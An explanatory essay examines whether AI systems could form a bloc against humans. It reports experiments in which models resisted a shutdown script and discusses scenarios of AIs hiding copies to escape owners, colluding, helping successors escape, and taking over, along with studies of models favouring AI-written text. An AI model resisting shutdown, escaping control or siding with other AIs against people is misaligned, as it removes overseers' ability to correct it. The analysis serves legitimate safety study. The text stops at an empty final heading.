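# Humans and AI systems as rival political or economic blocs

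## What it would mean for AI systems to form a bloc

An AI bloc is a set of AI systems that share interests, can decide and act together, and control resources that are not simply at a human owner's disposal. Nobody has observed one. The idea comes from writing on AI risk, where some authors expect that the main political or economic conflict will one day be between people and AI systems, as it has been between nations or classes in the past. A bloc would be economic if its members owned property, earned money and traded, and political if they lobbied, voted or governed. It could be both, and it would not have to be violent.

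The idea of artificial workers uniting against humans is older than AI. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers rise against the people they work for. Much of the early theoretical work on AI risk dealt instead with one overwhelmingly capable machine. The idea of many AI systems forming a bloc owes a lot to the economics of current AI. Training a model costs so much more than running it that a company able to train one can also run enough copies to resemble a population. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, treats that population as a possible party to a war and applies to it a theory that political scientists use for wars between states. In a story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems announce that they are the new government. A minority of humanity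 accepts them, including the staff of the company that built their robots. A world war follows between the people who accept the new rulers and the people who reject them, so humans fight on both sides.

### The systems and their owners

A model is a large file of numbers that training produces. Running it takes specialised computers, mostly in data centres. A copy is one of many running instances of the same model. Copies start out identical and diverge only because of their instructions and what they encounter during a task. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or a bank account.

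Writers on this subject usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is stronger than today's and can do most valuable work about as well as people or better. Goldstein narrows the range further. He argues that systems much weaker than people would pose little risk, and that vastly stronger ones would have no more reason to think strategically about humans than a walker has to think about an ant-hill.

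A misaligned system pursues goals its developers or users do not want. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model acquires its goals indirectly, through training that rewards certain behaviour, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Those goals may differ from the intended ones in situations that training did not cover. Misalignment is a property of a single system, though, and many misaligned systems could each have different unwanted goals, in which case they would have no common cause.

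AI models are currently property. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Google, usually keeps the model file to itself, runs copies on machines it owns or rents, and sells access. It can stop any of those copies or withdraw the model altogether, and a customer can end the session of an agent working for it. Some developers instead publish the file, making the model "open-weight". Anyone with the hardware can then run a copy, and the developer can no longer recall it, but each copy still normally runs on a machine that some person or firm pays for and can turn off. Any money an agent spends also normally comes from somebody's account. An agent that managed to hide a copy of itself on a machine without the owner noticing would escape these controls, at least for a while.

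### Four conditions

AI systems would amount to a bloc if four things were true of them:

1. **A common interest.** There is some outcome from which the members would gain as AI systems, whatever tasks they are doing and for whom.
2. **A way of deciding together.** Some procedure, however crude, turns their separate choices into a joint one that they then act on.
3. **Resources of their own.** They control money, computing power or other assets that no human owner can simply take back.
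4. **Recognition.** The members, or outsiders who deal with them, treat them as a side.

Here, a system has an "interest" in whatever helps it reach the goals it acts on, whether or not it has feelings or conscious experience.

Similar AI systems do not necessarily have a common interest. Suppose two copies of one model work for opposite parties in a lawsuit. They have the same weights (the numbers that make up the model) and much the same habits, but if each pursues only its client's case, a gain for one is a loss for the other. To meet the first condition, they would need to share another goal that the lawsuit does not affect, such as keeping the model in service.

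The second condition, joint action, requires a vote, a leader, a contract, or at least messages that lead some systems to change course because of what others intend to do. Ten thousand copies that respond to the same news in the same way may move a market without acting jointly, just as people who open their umbrellas when rain starts haven't decided anything together. How much coordination is needed depends on the purpose. For war, Goldstein requires enough collective decision-making to amass power that rivals a human state's. A work stoppage at one company would need far less, and he imagines AI systems starting with something of that kind.

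The useful test for the third condition is what happens when the owner tells the system to stop or asks for the money back. An agent that manages a customer's investments may move millions and still own nothing, since the customer can close the account. It would count as owning the funds if nobody else could reach them, or if closing the account would hurt the owner so much that the owner never would. The second case is a matter of degree and probably harder to spot.

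Recognition differs from the other conditions because people can supply it without the AI systems doing anything. Voters might come to speak of "the AIs" as an opponent even if the systems had no common interests and no way to confer. That would matter politically, but it would not make the systems a bloc. Where the other conditions hold, recognition allows a government to negotiate with the bloc, which it could not do without knowing the bloc existed.

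### Scenarios that resemble it

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, one system takes over alone. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) compares that outcome with a world of several powerful AIs. If a single AI ruled, humanity's survival would depend on its whim. With several, the effects of different systems may cancel out, and an AI may treat its rivals as a more urgent problem than people. The paper concludes that several AIs are probably safer for humans, which is plausible as long as they stay rivals. If they formed a bloc, humans would lose that protection. A bloc might not form, however, because misaligned power-seeking systems would compete with humans "and with each other", as Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts it.

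The boundary between one AI system and many is blurred. Goldstein allows his AI side to be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union, corporation or government of different AIs, since for his purposes the structure of the conflict matters more than the structure of the players. But the structure of the players matters a good deal to whether a bloc can form. A single agent doesn't need to reach agreement with others. A swarm of copies is harder to classify. If the copies can never differ in what they pursue, they are one agent in many places. Otherwise, they need some way to settle their differences, or they may break up like any other alliance.

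In another future, companies or states grow very powerful through AI they control. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that the greatest risks of AI are political and come from its use as a tool of military and economic competition among humans. People who could buy AI above the human level and enhance their own minds would outcompete people who could not. The owners of the AI would then form the dominant bloc. The AI systems would fail the third condition for as long as the owners could redirect them or switch them off. They may well fail the first too, since systems that serve rival firms have opposed tasks.

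The remaining cases, which already appear in the news, only resemble AI blocs: political parties that use AI as a mascot or a tool, and groups of people who disagree about AI.

### Parties and super PACs

Denmark's Synthetic Party is the closest example of an AI bloc, at least as it describes itself. An artists' collective, Computer Lars, and a non-profit art and technology organisation, the MindFuture Foundation, launched it in May 2022 with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its head. *A.I. chatbot is leading a Danish political party and setting its policies* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the party based all its policies on the chatbot. The material for them came from people, through forty years of Danish fringe party programmes and conversations with users on Discord. Leader Lars proposed a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish salary. When asked whether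 Denmark should support Russia or Ukraine, it answered that the country should support both.

Hearing also reported that humans would act as the medium for the chatbot's proposals, and that a few weeks before the November election the party had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed to stand. infoLibre's *Del chatbot al escaño* (2026) attributes the party's absence from the ballot to a Danish rule against parties without a legal basis in persons, though the lack of signatures alone would have kept it off. The party's co-founder Asker Staunæs, an artist and scholar, calls the chatbot a figurehead and discusses the party as part of his artistic work.

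Leader Lars met the fourth condition only slightly, in that the party presented it as a leader and members of the public questioned it as one. It met none of the other three. It was a single chatbot with no other members to decide with, and humans controlled the party's few resources. The party's programme called for putting AI on the human-rights agenda, but that doesn't show that any AI system acted on that interest. The other "AI candidates" that infoLibre describes also had people behind them. AI Steve, in the 2024 British general election, was the avatar of the businessman Steve Endacott, who was the actual candidate. Gaitana IA appeared on ballot papers in Colombia in 2026, but two people had registered as the actual candidates. Neither AI Steve nor Gaitana IA won a seat.

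Japan's Team Mirai ("Team Future") has been much more successful and is much less strange. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded it in May 2025. According to Asia Times, it won 3.97 million votes, 6.9% of the total, in the February 2026 lower house election. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) shows that it went from no seats to 11 out of 465, all through proportional representation. The party wants the state to use more AI, and its app Gikai uses AI to help summarise bills and collect citizens' opinions. It also campaigned on issues unrelated to AI, proposing to keep the consumption tax and compensate working families through tax credits and lower social contributions. Team Mirai meets all four conditions as a group of people, but the AI systems it uses are tools and meet none of them.

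The most expensive case is the spending by AI-focused super PACs on the 2026 US midterm elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts the spending at $72.3 million as of 6 November, using a tracker run by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. The tracker adds up what a hand-picked list of committees report to the Federal Election Commission (Transformer, *About This Tracker*), so a longer list would give a larger total. Other counts are higher. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million for one of the two biggest networks and, by the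 other network's own account, more than $63 million for the other. The $54 million seems to include a race for governor, which a tracker of federal elections leaves out. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million, but this is money donated, including to groups that do not disclose their donors.

By any of these counts, the money came from people and companies who disagree with one another. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants binding safeguards, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $40 million to its non-profit arm. A third camp, which Gage calls the AI Populists, draws on tech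 workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and it tries to make the industry's money a liability for candidates who take it. Gage counts six factions, three of which spent money on candidates.

The two large networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman then dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's own employees, according to NDTV Profit, so there was conflict within the company as well as between companies.

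Each network has a shared aim, officers who make decisions, a large budget and opponents who recognize it, so each is a bloc, but one made of humans. Leading the Future wants fewer rules on AI, but that primarily serves investors and developers, so it does not show that the network represents AI systems. Whether the systems would benefit from fewer rules is a separate question, and an AI developer also backs Public First, which wants more rules. No reporting on the midterms suggests that a model chose which races to fund or controlled a budget.

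### A people, or property

The literature contains two opposed intuitions. One is that AI systems are something like a people or a class. Goldstein suggests that AI and humanity might relate to each other like two ethnic groups in one country, and the strikes he imagines reflect a similar idea. If this is right, what AI systems have in common will eventually outweigh the differences among their employers.

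If AI systems are property divided among rival owners, they will be on as many sides as their owners are. Their position would resemble that of opposing lawyers, who share training and jargon and see more of each other than of their clients, but still generally work for their clients. Owners would also have strong reason to watch for disloyalty, and could use other AI systems to do it. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because lawyers who conspired against everyone else would be heavily outnumbered, and a large population of AI systems might not be.

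*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) presents both pictures within a few paragraphs. According to the paper, cooperation and conflict among AI agents simply reflect the interests of the humans they serve if the agents are altruistic, but if survival drives them, humans and AI become two species competing for finite resources. Each conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about the agents' motives, and the principle offers no way to choose between them. The first picture, in which AI systems are property, accurately describes who owns and directs them now. It is much less informative about what more capable agents would pursue if their owners' control weakened.

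## Whether AI systems would have interests in common

The usual case for a common interest among AI systems has four steps:

1. Advanced AI systems will have goals.
2. Some of those goals will conflict with human goals.
3. Whatever the goals are, an owner's power to retrain a system or shut it down gets in their way.
4. So AI systems share an interest in changing their status as property.

Goldstein defends something close to the first three. A bloc would need the fourth, which is also the weakest.

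### Goals that outlast a task

A very capable model could still do nothing until somebody asked it a question. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that capability requires goals, but he expects developers to build goal-directed systems because they will be worth a lot of money. Today's AI agents, which plan how to reach an objective that a user sets, are early versions of such systems. Goldstein adds that game-playing programs already chain their moves into long plans, and that AI companies have said they want to build highly autonomous systems.

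Having a goal in this sense may mean little. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models succeed because they adapt to context. One model's answers to different prompts can seem to come from inconsistent values, which is unsurprising because the model learned from texts by people who disagree. The paper also predicts that this will last, arguing that intelligence needs a plurality of values in an unpredictable world.

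AI systems can also have short-term goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI that helps someone make a billion dollars in a year by suggesting one step at a time, but whose only goal is the reward for each suggestion. Such a system may be more like a succession of short-lived agents than a single planner. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks people may well train AIs with long-term goals.

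AI systems can have a common interest only if they have some preference that persists when the task and the user change. Commercial demand for agents doesn't guarantee such a preference, since customers pay for an agent to pursue their goal and then stop.

### Conflict with human goals

Training often rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants. The philosopher David Thorstad retells several examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), although he is a sceptic. One agent was rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

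Thorstad objects that such cases establish too little. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly an enemy. The argument that AI systems will disempower humanity depends on systems giving far too little weight to human interests, and many of the known examples involve very simple agents. He asked GPT-4o, which he notes is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained why. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes the related point that AIs can learn human values from human data and that GPT-4 rarely misreads a request.

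But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a superintelligence might recognise the values that impartial and rational people would hold and still not act on them. The paper says it is uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours, which seems right.

Different goals don't always lead to conflict. Economists routinely assume that people want different things, and their models still predict a great deal of trade. In another exchange about the same argument, one of its defenders says that a powerful, unified agent with no concern for human welfare would plausibly try to take control. If the agent were less unified, or cared a little, he finds the outcome hard to predict. This is a problem for anyone who expects AI systems to form a bloc, because his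 prediction of a takeover depends on the unity that the argument's four steps are supposed to establish.

### What shutdown and retraining cost

The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. The standard example is staying in operation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a matter of logic, since a system that needs to run for some period to achieve its goal will achieve less of it if shut down early. Retraining poses a similar threat. Tarsney gives the example of a system whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If its developer changed that goal to minimizing the number, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to resist the change.

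Tarsney then tests how far this reasoning goes by modeling an agent with random preferences among outcomes, which it reaches by choosing branches of a decision tree. If one branch leaves open every outcome that another does, plus a few more, no agent can do worse by taking it, and some will do better. But if one branch leads to outcomes A or B and the other to C or D, nobody can say which gives the agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. He argues that the reasoning predicts more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

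An AI system that left its owner would seem to exchange one set of options for another. Its owner supplies processors and electricity, which it would have to find for itself once free. A system whose goal was to prove theorems might well prove more of them in a company's data centre than it would after escaping.

Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system may likewise have several goals, including some that favour the people who want to switch it off. *Scheming AIs* adds that seeking power takes effort and resources and may fail, which is one reason most people who could use a billion dollars never try to start a billion-dollar company.

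Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews some experimental evidence on shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

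These figures are less alarming given that the models had been told to finish a task that shutdown would interrupt. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when it told them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance also disappeared when the team explained that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased resistance in a model that wanted to survive. Thorstad concludes that the results provide little evidence about cases where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

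So the third step is true in a weak form. Shutdown is a setback for any system with goals it has not yet achieved, but how much that matters depends on what else the system values.

### From many interests to one

Even if every AI system would be better off if its owner could not switch it off, it would not necessarily have an interest in the other systems having the same freedom. Applicants for a job all want to be hired, for example, but none of them wants the others to be.

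AI systems with different goals would also have reason to be wary of one another, since they all run on the same kind of processors. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would compete for computing time with one whose goal is to prove theorems, and nobody could turn off a rival once it had been freed. Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising and could survive long enough to join it. The model can also foresee that a very large number of systems with different values would then be competing for power, and that it might end up with none.

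Competition does not rule out a common interest, though. Workers compete for jobs and can still all gain from a shorter working day. Similarly, a general rule, such as a law against deleting any model without a hearing, would protect every AI system, whatever its goals. The fourth step is therefore plausible for changes made through general rules, but much less plausible for individual escapes. A system that could hide a copy of itself somewhere safe would have little need for the rule and might prefer that its rivals go unprotected.

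### Barnett's objection and the replies

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argues that AI systems need not form a natural, unified coalition against people. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he expects some of them to be unaligned and to seek autonomy, either by escaping or by arguing for it. He also thinks that some AI systems will eventually coordinate with each other far better than humans can. But he doubts that being an AI will determine whose side a system is on. He compares AI systems to clever people, who could in principle band together and defeat everybody else but don't, partly because they do not usually think of themselves as a group. Barnett credits the economist Robin Hanson with a similar complaint, that people who fear AI tend to imagine all AIs as alike, and adds that AI systems would have their own reasons to want property to be secure.

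The objection that AI systems would not share interests is strongest if their goals vary at random. A system whose goal was to make paperclips would then have no more in common with one whose goal was to make staples than with a human, and humans would be another potential ally.

AI systems could have similar goals because their developers use similar designs, data and training methods. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith expects a company's models to have values much closer to those of its later models, or of a rival company's model, than to those of any given human. An early model might then help a later one escape without any agreement between them, because the later one would want the same things. But Carlsmith also allows that different training could make AI systems differ from one another more than people do.

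Even AI systems with very similar values might not have interests in common, just as two misers have the same values but each wants the same coin for himself. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that when many agents pursue similar goals, their combined actions can prevent any of them from succeeding. The similarity reply shows that AI systems may be more alike than Barnett's comparison with clever people suggests, but to show that they would have common interests, it needs a further premise about what their goals refer to.

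Another reply, from a comment on *Why not wait on AI risk*, is that AIs which wanted different things could still find "all of us against the humans" the most obvious alliance to join. If most of the AIs instead sided with humans against one AI, every member of that alliance would have to wonder who would be next. The comment notes that European colonisers fought each other and still ganged up on native peoples. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that such alliances form because powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. If a tribe secretly offers to help one colonial power against another, the two powers may have met several times before the tribe hears back, and found a bargain that suits them both better.

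This account explains well how enemies might share a prize, but it assumes that people are the weak party and have something worth taking. The opposite pattern also occurred in colonial history, when Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with the help of thousands of Tlaxcalan soldiers. A comment under the essay proposes another line-up, which would put AI systems on both sides of a war. Partly aligned AIs would gather around humanity, and the misaligned ones would form a counter-coalition out of necessity.

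### Two copies and a rival

Whether AI systems have interests in common depends largely on what their goals refer to. For example, a hospital might run A1, a copy of one developer's open-weight model, to prepare its bills, while an insurer runs A2, another copy, to dispute them. The hospital may replace A1 with B, a different model sold by a rival developer.

Suppose each system's goal is "my survival". Whether their interests overlap depends on what each system counts as itself. If A1 cares only about its own running copy, it places no value on A2's survival, and B is a direct threat. If all three systems see themselves this way, their goals are worded identically, but no two of them want the same outcome. If A1 instead regards the whole model as itself, it shares with A2 an interest in keeping the model in use, while B remains a competitor. *Scheming AIs* observes that developers constantly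 copy models and run them on different machines, which could influence the models' sense of identity, but it doesn't predict which sense of identity they will acquire.

Impersonal goals have the form "more of X in the world", no matter who produces it. If X is proofs of theorems, A1 and A2 want the same thing, and each values the other as a source of proofs. If B has acquired the same goal from similar training, all three have a common interest. A1 should even welcome being replaced by B, provided B would prove more. If B wants more weather records instead, it competes with the two copies for computing time, and they would have to reach an agreement before they could work together.

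| Pair | "This copy survives" | "This model survives" | More proofs, and B wants them too | More proofs, but B wants weather records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | No shared interest | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Either copy and B | Opposed if B is the replacement | Rivals for users | Shared | Only through a bargain |

People who fear collusion worry most about copies of the same system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) singles out copies because they are likely to share goals by construction. That is true of impersonal goals. It is also true of self-regarding goals if "self" means the model, but not if it means the running copy. Systems with different goals can also collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion to include cooperation that is bad for people between agents whose interests are merely complementary.

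Impersonal goals create the closest unity, but they unite everyone who shares them, including people. Human mathematicians also want more proofs, so they would be on the same side as A1. Such goals would divide AI systems from people only if AI systems converged on something that people don't want. Carlsmith's placeholder for such a goal is "data structure X", an object inside a computer that a whole family of models might come to care about.

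*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AI systems with rival owners might cooperate to protect the people they serve, and even negotiate a shared objective. A1 and A2 could settle the billing dispute because a settlement suited both the hospital and the insurer. An observer would see two AI systems agree, although neither had any interest of its own in the dispute.

Loyalty to AI systems as such would unite all three systems directly, but Carlsmith finds little reason to expect it. People do form groups based on very broad similarities, and some AI systems might come to see AI liberation as a moral cause, but he calls such reasoning speculative and warns against assuming that machines share human habits. Experiments on whether models favour one another address this question more directly than any argument from instrumental convergence.

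### A class, or an ethnic group

If AI systems are like a social class, their common interest comes from their position: they work with things that others own, and the owners keep the proceeds. The strikes that Goldstein imagines fit this description. The comparison is accurate in one respect, which is that members of a class can share an interest without being similar or liking each other, as when a miner and a weaver both want higher wages.

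The analogy between AI systems and workers fails because workers have to eat and sleep whoever employs them, and no employer can train them to stop wanting to go home. An AI system has no such needs apart from its goals, and its developer controls the process that produces those goals. Training might produce a lasting wish for independence, a wish to be useful, or no goal that lasts beyond a single task. A worker who leaves a job also keeps her body, while an AI system that leaves its owner loses the machine it runs on unless it has found another.

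Goldstein compares humans and AI systems to two ethnic groups, one of which has fewer rights and may eventually start a civil war. That group's members have a common interest because of how others treat them. A law that bars everyone of a certain descent from owning property gives rich and poor members the same grievance, even if they agree on nothing else. The comparison fits AI systems fairly well, because the law currently treats them all as property whatever their goals. Systems that had never heard of each other could therefore share an interest.

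However, ethnic groups usually have much more in common than a grievance. They have families, memories and often a language, and parents care what becomes of their children. AI systems learned their languages and most of what they know from people. Each new generation of models replaces the current one, so an ageing model might have more in common with an ageing human than with its successor, since both would want protection for those whose work is no longer worth much. Unequal treatment also creates a grievance only if those affected mind it. If a government ordered the deletion of every model above a certain size, the order would threaten all of those models equally, but a system that wanted only to finish its current task would have no reason to object once the task was done.

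## Whether AI systems favour one another in experiments

If AI systems were loyal to each other simply because they are AI systems, those with different goals could form a bloc without first striking a bargain. Two kinds of experiment offer evidence on whether current models have this loyalty. In one, researchers give a language model a text by a person and a text by a model, and record which it picks. In the other, they put a model in a position to save another AI system from shutdown. Loyalty is one possible explanation for the results, but there are others.

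A model might pick AI-written text because it prefers a style that other models also use. It might favour text or agents that come from its own weights. Or it might favour AI systems as a class, whoever built them. Only the last would help hold a bloc together. A preference for a style would benefit anyone who writes in it, including people, who can use a chatbot to do so in seconds. If each model favoured itself, AI systems would be divided into as many camps as there are models.

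These explanations predict different results:

| Test | Taste for a style | Favour towards own model | Favour towards AI systems as a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model chooses between its own text and another model's | Most models pick the same text | Each picks its own | No preference by author |
| The text stays the same but its label changes from "human" to "AI" | No change | No change, unless the label names the model itself | The label helps |
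| An AI agent and a human colleague face the same threat | No prediction | Protects its own copies | Protects the AI agent more |

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) used the label test on people. Raters who did not know the source had little preference between human and AI texts. When the researchers labelled the texts, swapping some of the labels, raters were biased against texts they believed an AI had written.

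### Products, papers and films

The best-known experiment on models is based on research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected 109 product listings, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five models then wrote competing versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human advert to a list of features, and each model wrote a new advert from the list. For the papers, the models read everything except the abstract. For the films, they got only a title and a year, so their summaries may have differed from the human ones in content as well as style.

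The same five models then acted as assistants, choosing which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy. They were given each pair twice, once in each order, because models often favour whichever option comes first. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time.

Models might pick AI-written adverts simply because they are better. To check, the team had 13 research assistants make the same choices without knowing which version was AI-written. Six people judged each kind of item. The percentages below are the shares of choices that went to the AI-written version.

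| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The rates also depended on which model was choosing. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study, covers a wider range of models. Mixtral 8x22B chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 95% of the time, GPT-4 itself did so 88% of the time, and a mid-sized Qwen model 84%. The smallest Qwen model chose them 53% of the time, barely above chance.

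The human comparison is the weakest part of the study, as the team acknowledges. It used only thirteen research assistants, who were not real customers. At least in the preprint, it also treated human and model non-answers differently. A person's "no preference" counted against the AI-written text, while the models' invalid answers were dropped from the total. Dropping the human non-answers too raises the human preference for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, which closes a good part of the gap with the models, but raises the figure for its product descriptions only from 28% to 30%. The product result therefore looks solid, while quality may explain much of the result for papers and films.

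Laurito and colleagues call their finding an "antihuman" bias and describe it as potential discrimination against humans as a class. They use "discrimination" narrowly, to mean a pattern of choices that depends on who the candidates are and not on other relevant factors. But the team did not tell the models who had written the texts, or test whether the models could identify the authorship. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which AI prose leads a model to rate whatever it describes more highly. They also allow that the models may have reacted to signs of the human authors' class or nationality, which AI prose tends to lack. The phrase "discrimination against humans as a class" therefore describes the outcome fairly but does little to explain its cause.

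If models were partial to their own writing, each should choose its own texts more often than the other models choose them. Żatuchin (2026) tested this with five models in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For products, a model's texts were chosen on average 78.8% of the time when the same model was choosing and 77.5% when another model was. Żatuchin then shuffled the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways, and 29 of the arrangements produced a gap at least as large, so chance could easily account for it. Across all three kinds of item, the gap was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would very probably have detected a true gap of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2 or 3.

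The grids show that the models agreed, with all five choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business, but anyone can recompute the figures from the original team's public data.

A shared taste for a style predicts this pattern. Favour towards AI systems as a class could also produce it, if the models recognised AI prose and favoured it for that reason. Two findings make this second explanation less likely. Models that favoured AI systems as a class should also have favoured GPT-3.5 to some extent, but they chose its film summaries no more often than people did. The same bias also occurs in search tools, where loyalty to AI systems is not a plausible cause. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews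 research on search tools that turn passages into numbers and rank them by similarity to a query. Dai and colleagues found that such tools rank AI-written passages above human passages with the same meaning, and other teams have found similar preferences for AI-generated images and videos. One hypothesis is that the tools treat predictable text as relevant, and language models usually produce very predictable text.

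All five models in the original experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin warns that the re-analysis applies only to them. Żatuchin also reviews more recent work, including a study by Wu and colleagues of how AI search engines choose among web pages. They inferred the rules that engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude seemed to follow, and found that the engines shared 79% to 84% of them. This is further evidence that models have similar preferences, though the study covered web pages in general and did not compare human-written pages with AI-written ones.

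A preference for a certain style could still harm people. Laurito and colleagues expect it to act as a tax on selling to AI assistants, since sellers would have to pay for a good model to write their pitch. In a more speculative scenario, companies keep the best models for their own agents, which gradually come to trade mostly with each other. The agents would then form something like a trading bloc, even though none of them had any interest in helping another. This would happen only if people were kept from using the strongest models, because anyone with access could produce the favoured prose too.

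### Résumés and self-preference

The question has higher stakes in hiring, because applicants increasingly use AI to write their résumés and employers use it to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, wrote new versions of each résumé, then judged their own versions against the human originals and other models' versions.

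After the team controlled for content quality, the major models' preference for résumés they had written over human-written ones ranged from 67% to 82%. Zero seems to mean no preference on this scale, because the paper also counts a score of 28% as a preference for the model's own text. If so, a score of 67% would be a much stronger bias than a model choosing its own résumé 67 times in 100. The team also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés, and the advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

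The abstract reports that models also consistently preferred their own résumés to those of other models, but the detailed results are more mixed. DeepSeek-V3 scored 69% in favour of its own résumés over Llama's and 28% over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference between their own résumés and those of other models. A consistent preference would be strong evidence against loyalty to AI systems as a class, since a model with that loyalty should not care which AI wrote a résumé.

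DeepSeek-V3's scores therefore look like favouritism towards its own résumés, unless those résumés were better than Llama's in some way the quality controls missed. A grid like Żatuchin's would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the other models also ranked DeepSeek's résumés first. GPT-4o's behaviour fits a shared taste for AI prose. It also fits loyalty to AI systems as a class, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

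Xu and colleagues think the bias arises because a model implicitly recognises text it could have produced. To weaken this self-recognition, they told models to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its substance, and separately had several models vote, including smaller ones that are worse at recognising their own work. These measures reduced the bias against human-written résumés by between 17% and 63%. The reduction does not prove that self-recognition causes the bias, because telling a model to focus on substance would also weaken a preference based on style.

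Research in which models judge answers suggests that they sometimes favour their own, but often only slightly. Much of this preference seems to come from style. According to Żatuchin's review, Chen and colleagues reduced it by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style. J. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other. Awuni and colleagues tested whether models favour answers from other models in the same family. After excluding every case in which a model judged its own answer, they found that answers from the judge's family gained between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

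A model's agreement with a passage can also look like favouritism. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, models answered a question using one passage from a search and one that a model had written, and three of the four leaned most towards passages they had written themselves. But a passage that a model writes about a question usually restates the answer the model would have given anyway. As Żatuchin points out, the experiment can't show whether the models favoured these passages because they had written them or because they agreed with them.

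Labels do have some effect of their own. Chae and colleagues, also in Żatuchin's review, found that self-preference disappeared on three of four criteria once they allowed for answer quality and how harshly each judge scored. Yet telling a judge that an answer was its own still changed the score. This is evidence that models respond to information about identity, though here the information concerned only the model's own identity.

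### Protecting another AI from shutdown

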